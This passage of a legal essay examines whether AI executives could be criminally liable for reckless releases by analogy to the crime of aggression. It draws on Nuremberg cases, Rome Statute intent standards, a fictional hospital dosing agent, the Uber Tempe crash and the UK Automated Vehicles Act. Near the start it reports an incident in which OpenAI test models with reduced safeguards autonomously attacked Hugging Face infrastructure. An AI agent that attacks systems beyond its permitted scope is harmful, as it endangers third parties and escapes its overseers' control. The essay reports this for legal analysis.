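The rearmament principle also limits how the offence could define the danger. Every highly capable model is dangerous in somebody's hands, so an offence based on danger alone would make it criminal to build one. The offence would have to cover only *avoidable* danger, meaning a serious risk that the company could have removed by reasonable precautions. Whether a danger was avoidable can sometimes be measured. OpenAI found after the incident that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the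 model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

Even so, that figure does not prove that running the test was wrong. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do, which would help it decide what protection they needed. It could have learned this with better isolation and monitoring, so their absence is the stronger ground for criticism. A badly drafted offence could discourage testing altogether. That would leave prosecutors with less evidence, because the best evidence of danger usually comes from a developer's own tests.

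### No crime without prior law

None of these candidates could support a prosecution today merely because a release resembles aggression. Under the principle of legality (*nullum crimen sine lege*), a court may convict only for conduct that was already criminal when it took place. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A legislature may copy the structure of aggression into a new offence, but that offence could not cover the policy decisions behind the July 2026 incident, which predate it.

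The Nuremberg defendants objected that waging aggressive war was not a crime when they did it. The judges answered that Germany had renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, so its leaders must have known that they were acting unlawfully. Critics replied that the pact bound states and set no punishment for individuals. AI executives would have a stronger objection, because no similar pact covers their conduct. The agreement creating the Special Tribunal commits it to the legality principle, which forbids retroactive punishment, but the objection is weaker there because Ukraine's criminal code punished aggression before the tribunal existed.

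The principle of legality also requires an offence to be clear enough for people to know when they are committing it. A harm threshold is reasonably clear, at least about what the prosecution must prove happened. A standard of avoidable danger is unclear, because experts may disagree about both the size of a risk and the burden of removing it. The developer's framework is clear to the people who wrote it, but using it would let a private company decide what counts as a crime.

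### Could "manifest" serve as a filter?

The word "manifest" might make a danger-based offence more precise, but it cannot create one. In the crime of aggression, it describes a state's violation of the Charter, which must already prohibit the conduct. As in international law, a legislature would therefore need one rule that prohibits the underlying conduct and another that makes manifest violations of that prohibition a crime.

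The lower level could be a civil duty to take reasonable care against serious harm whenever a company puts an AI system to use, internally or externally. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have done part of this work. Both American statutes still include a legislative finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but neither turns it into a general duty. The upper level would make a breach criminal only if it was manifest by its character, gravity and scale:

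- *Character* would describe the company's conduct. Ignoring its own test results or hiding them from reviewers would count, while a reasonable judgment that turned out badly would not.
- *Gravity* would cover death, serious injury or a real danger of either. A legislature could add very large economic losses.
- *Scale* would count everyone the policy exposed to the risk, across any number of incidents.

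The character of a breach should be defined by the deployment policy rather than by what the AI system did, because the policy-setters' guilt should depend on their policy. The American statutes partly look to the system's conduct. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. At Hugging Face, the agents' behaviour was flagrant, but the company's failings were gaps in monitoring and missed warnings. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. On the known facts, a court would probably not find a manifest breach the first time, but a company that ran similar tests unmonitored after such a warning would be much harder to excuse.

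Requiring a manifest breach would protect developers in cases where informed people honestly disagreed about a release. But it might also protect a company that tested poorly if the whole industry did the same, because a court might hesitate to call such a common failure manifest. The legal standard would have to include what was reasonably possible as well as what competitors did.

A defendant could also object that "manifest" is too vague for a criminal statute. But in 2004 the English Court of Appeal rejected a similar objection to the test of "gross" negligence when it upheld the manslaughter convictions of two doctors after a patient's death. The 1974 definition of aggression reduces vagueness by listing examples, such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, and an AI statute could do the same.

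### The candidates in the hospital case

The AI statutes do not help much with the fictional medication agent. One death is far below their threshold for catastrophe, a pharmacist checked the orders, and dangerous dosing is not among the practices banned in Europe. Older law on medical devices might apply, and some breaches of it are crimes in the United States. A hospital safety law may therefore supply a better underlying wrong in this case than any AI statute.

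The developer's framework would help only if it covered overdoses. If the developer had publicly promised that no more than 1 order in 1,000 would be dangerous, releasing an agent that had tested at 4 in 1,000 would be a clear breach. But the developer could have avoided the breach by deleting the promise a week earlier, without changing the risk to the patient.

The result of a harm test depends entirely on where the legislature sets the threshold. Suppose that two dangerous orders a day get past this hospital's pharmacists and that about one in 35 of them is fatal. If one death is enough, the wrong appears in the third week, although the deployment policy has not changed since the first day. If the law requires more than 50 deaths, prosecutors might wait more than two years, and no single incident would meet the threshold by itself.

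The danger test applies from the first day, when dangerous orders begin to reach patients. The developer had measured the error rate, and the head of safety had proposed an eight-week delay. If the developer would have corrected most of the errors in that time, the danger was avoidable. Switching off the warnings for borderline doses also counts towards the character of the breach.

A court would still have to compare the agent's rate of dangerous orders with the rate among the hospital's doctors before its release. If the doctors had written 8 dangerous orders in every 1,000, the agent halved the rate, and releasing it might not be a manifest breach even though a patient died. If they had written only 1 in 1,000, the agent quadrupled the rate, and the case for a manifest breach would be much stronger.

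## Knowledge, intention and risk

To convict the people who set the company's policy, a prosecutor would have to prove each person's state of mind as well as a manifest breach by the company. The High Command judges required actual knowledge of a plan for aggressive war. A government that invades its neighbour intends the invasion, whereas the developer of the hospital's medication agent wants every dose to be right. Its executives may accept some risk of overdoses in return for an earlier release, but nobody at the company gains from an overdose. If an AI offence required the state of mind of someone who launches a war, it would not cover most of the people it was written for.

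### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets separate default mental requirements for a crime's conduct, circumstances and consequences. For aggression, the unlawfulness of the war is a circumstance. Under the official elements of the crime, the leader must know the facts that make the war a manifest violation of the UN Charter, but need not have reached any legal conclusion about them.

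Consequences cause the most difficulty. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A poisoner who wants the victim dead meets the first test, even if the poison is weak and will probably fail. Someone who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect insurance on the cargo meets the second, because they know the crew will die, even if they don't want that to happen.

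Neither test obviously covers a person who thinks that a consequence *may* occur. The leading ruling on this is the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), on whether Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, should stand trial for his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. The judges held that Article 30 excludes recklessness. They read "will occur" as "virtual certainty", meaning that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it. They reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted a lower standard. The drafting history supported this reading, because negotiators in Rome had deleted a paragraph defining recklessness that had survived successive drafts. The judges also relied on the Statute's rule that courts must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly.

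Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, recounts that in 2007 a different panel of the Court had accepted a lower standard in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. Under that standard, it was enough that the suspect saw a risk of the crime and reconciled himself to it. The appeal judgment in the same case, *The Prosecutor v. Thomas Lubanga Dyilo* (International Criminal Court, 2014), settled the matter for practical purposes by adopting virtual certainty. Most scholars agree with this strict reading, though a minority still argue that Article 30 covers some conscious risk-taking.

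Greipl sees a practical advantage in the minority view. Nobody can predict exactly what a learning system will do, so a test of near-certainty lets its users escape liability by pointing to its unpredictability. If accepting a risk were enough for guilt, developers and users would have a reason to agree on how predictable a system must be before anyone relies on it. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, also treats Article 30 as a serious obstacle to prosecuting harm by autonomous weapons. These are good reasons for a legislature to choose a lower standard, but they do not show that the Statute's drafters chose one.

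A national legislature may depart from Article 30, as the Statute itself does in places. The article applies "unless otherwise provided", and the rule on command responsibility extends to military commanders who did not know of the crimes but should have. Bo adds that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of indiscriminate attack. International law therefore already allows people in authority to be held liable on a less demanding mental element than virtual certainty.

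### Would the IG Farben defence work for an AI executive?

The IG Farben directors were acquitted of crimes against peace because prosecutors could not prove that they knew Hitler was planning aggressive war. The tribunal found that his plans were not common knowledge in Germany, and it declined to infer the directors' knowledge from the scale of rearmament.

Common knowledge would be equally weak evidence against an AI executive. Publicly warning that AI might cause a catastrophe does not show that an executive knew a medication agent gets doses wrong. Zamani cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's phrase "generic risk-taking" for decisions made with only a vague awareness of possible harm and no concrete understanding of a system's limits. According to Just Security, awareness of general risks is also unlikely to support a prosecution of a developer in the United States.

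Inferring knowledge from a person's position is much more promising in the case of AI. The IG Farben directors supplied chemicals and had to guess what a secretive government would do with them. An AI developer evaluates its own product before release and receives incident reports afterward. It often records the test results and known risks in a document called a system card. Bo lists testing and a system's track record among the things that can make a risk foreseeable to its developers.

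The directors' first excuse, that they were not military experts, would help an AI executive very little, because a developer employs experts whose job includes explaining the results to whoever approves the release. Saying that nobody can explain why a model makes a particular error would not help much either. Greipl points out that most people could not say exactly how a kettle works but know that it boils water. Similarly, an executive who knows that the agent produces dangerous doses does not also need to know why.

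The second excuse, that the directors had incomplete information, is better. They did not know the strength of neighbouring armies, and a developer may not know how many pharmacists are on duty or how carefully they check. Pre-release tests can also be misleading if a model behaves differently in use.

Hindsight also remains a danger. Dated test reports help establish what people knew before a release, but a large developer produces many warnings, and after a death the one that came true will look obvious. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's leaders did not know how significant their staff's early observations were. A court would have to establish whether the warning reached the defendant, and in what form.

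The United Nations review quotes the IG Farben judges as explaining that they had asked how the situation appeared, "or should have appeared", to the defendants at the time. Taken literally, "should have appeared" is a negligence standard. The judges did not apply that standard, since they acquitted for lack of actual knowledge, but it would have been a natural starting point if they had wanted to convict.

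An AI developer's leadership therefore has a considerably weaker defence than the directors had about the facts of its own product. The defence is stronger about how customers use the product, and it may succeed completely for someone who never received the test results.

### Knowing the rate without knowing the victim

In the hospital case, the developer's tests showed that 4 in every 1,000 orders contained a dangerous dose, but nobody could have said which order would kill, or whom. Not knowing who the victim will be matters little in law. Greipl notes that someone who fires into a group without choosing a target intends to harm whoever is hit. Legal systems differ on a person who aims at one victim and hits another. English law transfers the intention to the actual victim, while the prevailing German view is that the shooter attempted to kill the first person and negligently killed the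 second. This difference does not affect a developer, who aims at nobody.

The harder problem is that the size of the risk depends on how many orders under the policy one counts. Two dangerous orders a day get past the pharmacists. If, as before, each has a 1 in 35 chance of being fatal, independently of the others, the chance of at least one death among *n* such orders is 1 − (34/35)ⁿ.

| Part of the policy | Dangerous orders reaching patients | Chance of at least one death |
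|---|---|---|
| A single order | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 175,000 |
| One day | 2 | 6% |
| Two weeks | 28 | 56% |
| 30 days | 60 | 82% |
| 90 days | 180 | More than 99% |

A defence lawyer would cite the figure for the single order and a prosecutor the figure for the 90 days, and both figures are correct. Johnson writes in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* that courts routinely make the lawfulness of a risk depend partly on the objective probability of harm, while most theorists of criminal law deny that such objective probabilities exist. The table gives the theorists some support, since the figure changes with what one counts.

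The aggression model gives one reason to assess the risk of a policy as a whole. If the wrong lies in the policy, the relevant probability is that the policy will kill somebody, which is virtually certain over three months. A policy-setter who knew all the figures could therefore have "knowledge" even by the standard of the Bemba decision.

Few policy-setters would know all the figures, however. The test result gives only the first. To be certain of a death, the chief executive would also have to know how many errors the pharmacists miss and how often a missed error is fatal. A chief executive who honestly believed that the pharmacists would catch every error would not be certain of any death. The pharmacists' check is part of the ordinary course of events at a hospital, not an unforeseen event that happens to save the patient.

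Judging knowledge across the whole policy is also too broad a test. If a system causes one death in every 10 million uses and people use it a billion times, it will cause about 100 deaths. Car manufacturers know that people will die in even their best-designed cars. At a large enough scale, almost every useful product is virtually certain to kill someone, so this kind of knowledge doesn't distinguish careless companies from careful ones. A careful company differs because its risk is small and worth taking, but another element of the offence, presumably the requirement of a manifest breach, would have to account for that.

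### What decided four American cases

American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over known dangers and over products or services that other people misused. Just Security compares four of them.

In the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour, three courts disagreed about what risk a defendant must be aware of to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought murder required knowledge of a high probability of death. The Court of Appeal thought disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. California's Supreme Court required awareness of endangering life. The choice of test would matter a great deal for the medication agent, because a release that will injure many patients might have only a modest chance of killing one in its first week.

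Knoller had personally received specific evidence of the danger. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock, and neighbours and professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them. The closest equivalent would be an AI executive who received a series of reports of dangerous doses from the agent in use, each recommending that the warnings be restored, and who decided every time to leave them off.

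The prosecution of Ford over the Pinto relied on a similar theory. Just Security infers from the acquittal that the jury did not think the executives' knowledge and inaction amounted to criminal recklessness, but juries do not give reasons. Unlike Knoller's case, the Pinto case involved a trade-off between cost and safety, which every manufacturer makes in some form. To convict, the jury would have had to find that Ford's trade-off was criminal.

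Prosecutors had to prove more than awareness of a risk when they charged Backpage, a classified advertising website, and FedEx in connection with their customers' crimes. In 2018 the Justice Department charged seven people involved in running Backpage. One charge, facilitating prostitution, required intent to promote or assist the unlawful business. According to the indictment, employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and the company capped the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its sales and marketing director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. Three more officers, including a co-founder and the chief financial officer, were convicted at trial.

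FedEx had given illegal pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else. Shortly before the government dropped its case against FedEx, the judge had asked prosecutors to present testimony from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with the company regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. UPS, a rival, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. Just Security explains the different outcomes for FedEx and Backpage by how closely Backpage had fitted its service to the crime. Backpage's staff gave detailed help that was useful only to people selling something illegal, and its business depended on those sellers.

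If some customers use a developer's general-purpose model for fraud, the developer is in roughly FedEx's position. A developer that removes safeguards at fraudsters' request and markets the result to them is closer to Backpage. The Justice Department seems to accept this distinction. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said in a speech on digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

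That reassurance concerns misuse by other people, whereas the agent in the hospital case made mistakes while doing the job its developer sold it to do. Knoller and Ford are therefore the more relevant precedents. They show that American law can reach a person who disregards a danger without wanting the harm, although juries may be slow to apply that idea to a product decision.

### Three possible mental elements

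Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, ranks purpose as the worst state of mind. An offence aimed at policy-setters would exclude nearly every developer if it required purpose, which leaves knowledge, recklessness and negligence as candidates.

A legislature could require *knowledge that serious harm will follow*. This standard is closest to the law of aggression and suits the gravity of an offence modelled on that law. It gives fair warning, because nobody commits the crime by misjudging a risk. It also protects executives from juries who reason backwards from a death. But the IG Farben acquittals show how hard such knowledge is to prove, even against people who contributed greatly to a catastrophe. The legislature could soften the standard a little by adopting Simons's definition of knowledge, which includes a belief that harm is very likely. Even under that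 definition, the pharmacists' involvement would keep the developer from believing that harm was very likely.

*Recklessness* describes the usual failing much better. An executive who reads that 4 in 1,000 doses are dangerous, hears that eight weeks' work might fix most of them and releases the agent anyway has consciously taken a risk. After acquitting the IG Farben directors, Judge Hebert wanted the law of aggression to cover this state of mind. National courts are used to applying it to killings. Bo explains that the American Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, defines manslaughter as reckless killing, and that in Germany willingly taking the risk of causing death is enough for manslaughter. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustified, a protection that knowledge lacks, so a developer whose agent makes half as many errors as the doctors it replaces has a good defence.

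The drawback of a recklessness standard is that trials would often depend on whether the risk was "unjustified". Every release of a powerful system involves known risks, so awareness would often be easy to prove. Experts disagree about whether the benefits justify those risks, and a jury would have to decide that with a victim's family in court. Requiring a manifest breach would reduce the problem by excluding the closer cases.

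*Gross negligence* would cover executives who never noticed a danger that any competent person in their position would have seen. English courts already convict doctors of manslaughter on this basis. The same standard would cover the chief executive who approves a medication agent without asking how often it gets the dose wrong. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care people took over it. That evidence would include the dose warnings that the engineer switched off.

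There are two strong arguments against criminal liability for negligence. The accused never chose to endanger anyone, and many people think prison should be reserved for those who did. The standard of competence is also unsettled in an industry that releases new kinds of product every few months, whereas doctors can be compared with generations of their colleagues. Bo's treatment of programmers suggests a sensible limit, which is to hold people responsible only for risks within their own function. An executive approving a medication agent has to think about doses, but may have no reason to think about a flaw in the hospital's network.

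Recklessness seems a better general standard than intention or knowledge. It matches what policy-setters do wrong, and it lets a company defend a risk it took for good reasons. It departs from the law of aggression, though, so it has to be justified by ordinary criminal law.

### The reward for not testing

Suppose a rival company builds the same agent but runs no dosing tests. Its agent makes equally frequent and dangerous errors, but its executives don't know the error rate. A knowledge standard would shield them from liability and expose the executives who paid for tests, because the test results would be evidence of what they knew. A recklessness standard has the same flaw, since it requires awareness of the risk. If the offence made ignorance the safest course for executives, it would leave patients worse off than having no offence.

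The doctrine of wilful blindness answers part of this objection. If the rival's chief executive cancelled the tests for fear of the results, a court could treat them as knowing what the tests would have shown. The same would apply to an executive who told staff to keep error rates out of the summaries. But the doctrine covers only people who deliberately avoid the facts, not a company that was in a hurry and never considered testing. An executive who cancelled a test for fear of the results could also easily cite cost or lack of time as the reason.

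The incentive to avoid testing is also weaker than it first looks. Under a recklessness standard, a good test result is excellent evidence for the defence, and a bad one does no harm to an executive who responds by delaying the release or restoring the warnings. Testing increases the risk of conviction only for someone who would go ahead despite a bad result. But executives must decide whether to test before they know the result, and some would rather not test because a bad result may mean an eight-week delay and the loss of a funding round.

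A duty to test closes more of the gap. Medicines law requires a manufacturer to produce trial results before it may sell a drug. A statute could similarly require a developer to test a system for the foreseeable dangers of each use it is sold for, and to send the results to whoever approves the release. Failing to do so would be an offence in itself, probably a lesser one. The Californian and New York statutes do not impose this duty, because the harm from a wrong dose is far below their threshold for catastrophe.

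Under such a duty, somebody has to specify what counts as an adequate dosing test, or companies will run easy tests and file the results. For a new type of agent, there may be no accepted method. A legislature might use recklessness as the main standard and allow a conviction for gross negligence only when the accused had ignored a specific duty to test or to read the results. Ignorance of the risk would then be no excuse for people who had ignored such a duty, while anyone else could be convicted only if they had been aware of the risk.

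### Three people in the hospital case

The facts of the hospital case do not establish whether the chief executive read the test results, so the table includes both possibilities. It covers only the mental element, on the assumption that the release was otherwise a manifest breach.

| Person | Knowledge that serious harm will follow | Recklessness | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who read the results | Probably not at release, but possibly later | Yes | Yes |
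| Chief executive who did not read them | Only if they avoided them deliberately | Only if they avoided them deliberately or learned of the danger another way | Probably |
| Board member | No | No, unless they suspected what the summary left out | Possibly |
| Head of safety | Probably not at release, but possibly later | Yes, if signing the record counts as taking the risk | Yes, on the same condition |

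At release, the chief executive could say that they trusted the pharmacists. By the third week, however, 28 dangerous orders had reached patients. If the hospital had been reporting these to the developer and the chief executive had read the reports, they could no longer reasonably trust the pharmacists, or credibly claim to. As under the High Command test, liability could begin at that point, because leaving the agent running would be a new decision, made with much better information than the first.

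A chief executive who never opened the test report has a weaker defence than it may seem, because the head of safety had advised a delay. Someone who hears that advice and does not ask why is at least careless. If they cut the conversation short because they could guess the reason, a court might well find wilful blindness.

The board member has nearly the same defence as the IG Farben directors, which was that they were senior and supported the enterprise but did not know. The board member could be convicted only for gross negligence, and the case would depend on whether a competent director, given a one-page summary about software that orders medicines, would have asked how often it was wrong. That does not seem much to expect, but directors rely on management to tell them what matters, and failing to ask one question is a weak basis for a prison sentence.

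The head of safety probably understood the danger best, and their memo advising delay is the clearest proof of it. A prosecutor could use the memo to show awareness of the risk, and then point to the signature. On state of mind alone, the head of safety is easier to convict than the board member who asked no questions, despite having tried to slow the release. None of the three mental elements corrects this, so any protection for the head of safety has to depend on what they did after giving the warning.

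## Who would be excused: operators, engineers and executives who objected

The head of safety advised a delay, while a board member asked nothing. Whether the head of safety should be easier to convict depends on how the law treats people who object to a policy and how far the follower exclusion reaches. The exclusion's reach is easy to misread.

The exclusion covers only the crime of aggression. The IG Farben judges acquitted all 23 directors and officials of crimes against peace, but convicted 13 of them on other counts, for plundering occupied countries or using slave labour. The High Command judges convicted 11 of their 13 defendants of war crimes and crimes against humanity. They sentenced two of them to life in prison, even though those two generals had too little influence over policy to be guilty of starting the war.

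### Starting a war and fighting it

International law separates the rules on whether a state may use force (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules on conduct in war (*jus in bello*), which govern whom soldiers may attack, which weapons they may use and how they must treat prisoners. The rules on conduct bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. A conscript in the aggressor's army who attacks only military targets therefore commits no crime, but a soldier who shoots prisoners commits a war crime even when defending their own country.

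Under the proposed model, deciding to release an AI system corresponds to starting a war, and using the system corresponds to fighting. A court would judge the two separately:

| | The operator used the system with care | The operator used it with criminal carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| The release was justified | Nobody is guilty | The operator is guilty |
| The release was a manifest breach | The policy-setters may be guilty | Both may be guilty |

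On this reading, the model adds an offence for those who set deployment policy and leaves existing offences unchanged. A pharmacist who approves orders without looking at them would be in the same legal position as before.

The two parts overlap more for AI than they do in war. Aggression and the murder of prisoners are different events with different victims, but the hospital case involves one death, which followed from both the release and the pharmacist's approval. The chief executive's lawyer would argue that the pharmacist's mistake broke the chain of causation, and the pharmacist's lawyer would blame the release. A legislature can avoid most of this argument by defining the leaders' offence as setting a manifestly dangerous policy, so that prosecutors need not apportion responsibility for the death between the two defendants.

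Engineers build a system but neither decide on its release nor run it. Their nearest counterparts in the High Command case were the staff officers who planned campaigns and prepared the means to carry them out. According to the United Nations review, the judges held that such work below the policy level was not the "planning" or "preparation" that international law makes criminal. Under the same rule, an engineer who trains a model for other people to release would be excused.

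### Could the line go lower?

Two of the judges' five reasons for limiting liability to the policy level still need to be tested against the case of a company. One was that liability would have no rational stopping point if it extended below the leaders. The other was that nobody should have to judge whether their own side is in the right.

The first reason is much weaker for a company than for a nation at war. A developer has far fewer people, and its approval records and code changes can show who did what, so a prosecutor could, for example, single out those who removed a safeguard.

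Knowledge alone would still be a bad test of guilt. If reading a risk report and continuing to work were enough, the 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted versions might all be at risk of prosecution over a release that hardly any of them could stop. The company's lawyers would also advise it to show the next report to fewer people.

The second reason was that a citizen risked becoming either a criminal or a traitor. An engineer who refuses to work on a release may lose a job and valuable shares, but nobody will charge them with treason. The judges, as quoted in the United Nations review, also worried about citizens who had to decide on facts of which they had "but vague knowledge", but an engineer who ran the dosing tests knows exactly how often the agent failed.

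Even so, the engineer cannot tell from the test result alone whether the release was justified. That also depends on how often doctors make the same mistakes and how well the hospital's pharmacists check for them. The engineer may know neither, and experts may disagree about how safe such an agent has to be, so it is reasonable to spare junior staff that judgment. An instruction to falsify a test result is different, because anyone can see that it is wrong without assessing the whole release. Similarly, soldiers need not decide whether a war is lawful, but they must refuse to shoot prisoners.

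Excusing junior staff would also help prosecutors, who need insiders to show who actually controlled a release. Engineers who fear prosecution for having built the system have a strong reason to say nothing.

### The test car in Tempe

Just Security notes that criminal law has traditionally focused first on whoever was operating a technology. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide and declined to charge the company. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

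The evidence against Vasquez was strong. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Vasquez's account had streamed a television show throughout the trip, including 39 minutes on a public road. Nothing blocked the view of the pedestrian during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Vasquez's lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

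The same investigation found serious failings in how Uber's self-driving division ran its tests:

- In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Vasquez had begun training for the second seat.
- Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Simulations predicted that Volvo's braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.
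- The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.
- Managers seldom checked the cameras that filmed operators. They had still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine of them got more training and nine lost their jobs.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and the company's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on management, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the organisation's actions and decisions (ISHN, *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*).

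Of these facts, the 18 phone violations matter most to the proposed model. They show that people in the company knew operators sometimes looked at phones, yet the company ran its cars without a second person who might have noticed. They do not show which executive knew, and the company may have discovered some of the violations only after the crew change. A prosecutor would have needed to settle both points before charging anyone with recklessness.

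The danger was at least partly avoidable. When testing resumed nine months later, the cars had two operators again, a camera that alerted supervisors when the driver looked away, and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The company had also limited testing to 25 miles per hour, so making the tests safer somewhat slowed its learning.

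Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names what many people see in the case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for an accident, and so protects the technology, despite having little control over what it did. Elish bases the idea on several well-known accidents and their press coverage. MIT Technology Review quotes Elish's blunter phrase, "liability sponge".

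The Tempe case fits the idea only in part, because Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and the job of watching the road. But attention tends to lapse when a machine seldom needs intervention, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Bo argues that if a badly designed interface caused a driver's failure to act, the driver might escape criminal responsibility. Bo also doubts that designing interfaces is a programmer's job. If both points are right, only the people who managed the project could be held responsible for such a death.

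Drivers of ordinary cars have faced charges too. NHPR mentions a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in California in 2019 and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was thought to be the first felony case over a partly automated system. Drivers using such systems must keep watching the road, and failing to do so breaks an ordinary duty of driving, whatever the manufacturer did. These cases therefore fit the model, which treats use separately. They would count against current practice only if a manufacturer's own decisions had made the crash much more likely and nobody had examined those decisions.

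### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* seems to do the opposite of what the Arizona prosecutors did, because it protects the person in the driving seat and creates offences for which senior managers can be prosecuted.

The protection is for a "user-in-charge". This is someone who could take control of a car but is not doing so, because the car is driving itself in a mode that the government has authorised. The UK Parliament provided that such a person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. The protection has limits:

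- It normally ends when the car has told the user to take over and the time allowed has run out.
- It does not apply if the user tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it has no authorisation to.
- It does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user gets no help from it.

A user who relies on the protection must prove that they were in charge in this sense and that the time for taking over had not run out.

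Vasquez would not have qualified. Under the Act, a car drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or the road with a view to stepping in immediately, and Uber employed Vasquez to do that monitoring. The Californian Tesla driver would fail for the same reason, and so would the hospital pharmacist if a legislature extended the rule to medicine. The Act therefore supports excusing people whom the system has relieved of a task, but not people whose task is to catch the system's mistakes.

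The offences for managers are also narrow, because they concern information about safety and not the decision to put an unsafe car on the road. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information when required. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum rises to 14 years.

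Two provisions extend the basic offence to individuals. Under the first, a senior manager who "consents to or connives in" the offence is also guilty. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how the relevant activities are managed or organised. Under the second, a person whom the company has nominated as responsible for the information is guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Read literally, the Act also exposes both the manager and the nominated person to the 14-year offence, because that offence applies to anyone who has committed the basic one.

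The nominated person could be an expendable officer, as critics of such rules fear. The Act reduces this risk a little by requiring the person's consent to the nomination, and the rule on senior managers prevents a company from confining liability to its nominee.

An executive who honestly tells the government about a dangerous flaw commits none of these information offences. That makes sense where ministers decide which cars may drive themselves, because ministers can use the information to refuse or withdraw permission. But where a developer needs no permission to release a system, honest disclosure would not prevent the release. An AI statute that copied only these offences would not criminalise the decision to release a dangerous system.

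The Act's rules on interviewing employees may be more useful to copy. The government can require a company to produce employees for interview, but prosecutors generally cannot use an employee's answers against that employee at a later trial, except for a few offences such as giving false information. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer could say who ordered a safeguard switched off, and prosecutors generally could not use that answer to convict the engineer.

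None of these provisions had taken effect by 12 June 2026. The UK Parliament left most of the Act to start on later dates. Only two amendments in the part on criminal liability were in force, and they extend to software the older offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services started on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

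Ministers cannot authorise a self-driving car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in June in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027, so it will be some time before a court can show how the protection for users and the offences for managers work together.

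### The case for charging operators

The follower exclusion does not give operators a general immunity, so those who misuse a system on purpose would still be liable for that misuse. A clerk who uses a company's AI agent to steal from customers is a thief, and the agent's faulty release would be no defence. The British Act similarly denies protection to users who tamper with a car. It also makes it an offence to use a self-driving car that is obviously in a dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies.

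Other operators are the last effective check. The hospital's pharmacists stop 38 of every 40 dangerous orders, so patients would suffer badly if the pharmacists checked less carefully. The threat of prosecution may help to keep them attentive, though professional discipline and concern for patients presumably do more. But the threat can't give them more time. If ten pharmacists share the 10,000 daily orders and each works eight hours without a break, they have about 29 seconds per order, and only 4 of every 1,000 orders contain a dangerous dose. Punishing a pharmacist for losing concentration does little to change those conditions. The hospital manager can change them by hiring more pharmacists, and the developer can do so by improving the agent.

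The third argument is that an engineer can resign, whereas a soldier who leaves the front may face a court martial. The High Command judges did rely on military discipline when they described soldiers as instruments of the policy-makers. But the exclusion has never depended on compulsion alone, since the IG Farben judges also treated civilian directors, who were not under military discipline, as followers.

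Being free to leave also gives an employee little power over the policy. If the engineer had resigned rather than switch off the warnings, a colleague would probably soon have switched them off instead. Being able to resign weakens an excuse based on pressure, such as "I had to do it", but it does not show that the engineer could have changed the release. An employee who could have resigned therefore has a poor excuse for doing something wrong in itself, such as hiding test results, but merely staying in the job does not make an employee a policy-setter.

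### What should count as dissent?

The follower exclusion does not cover policy-setters who object, so they need a different protection. Under the High Command test, a person at the policy level who hindered the policy as far as they could lacked criminal intent. None of the defendants in that trial benefited from this rule, because none had reached that level.

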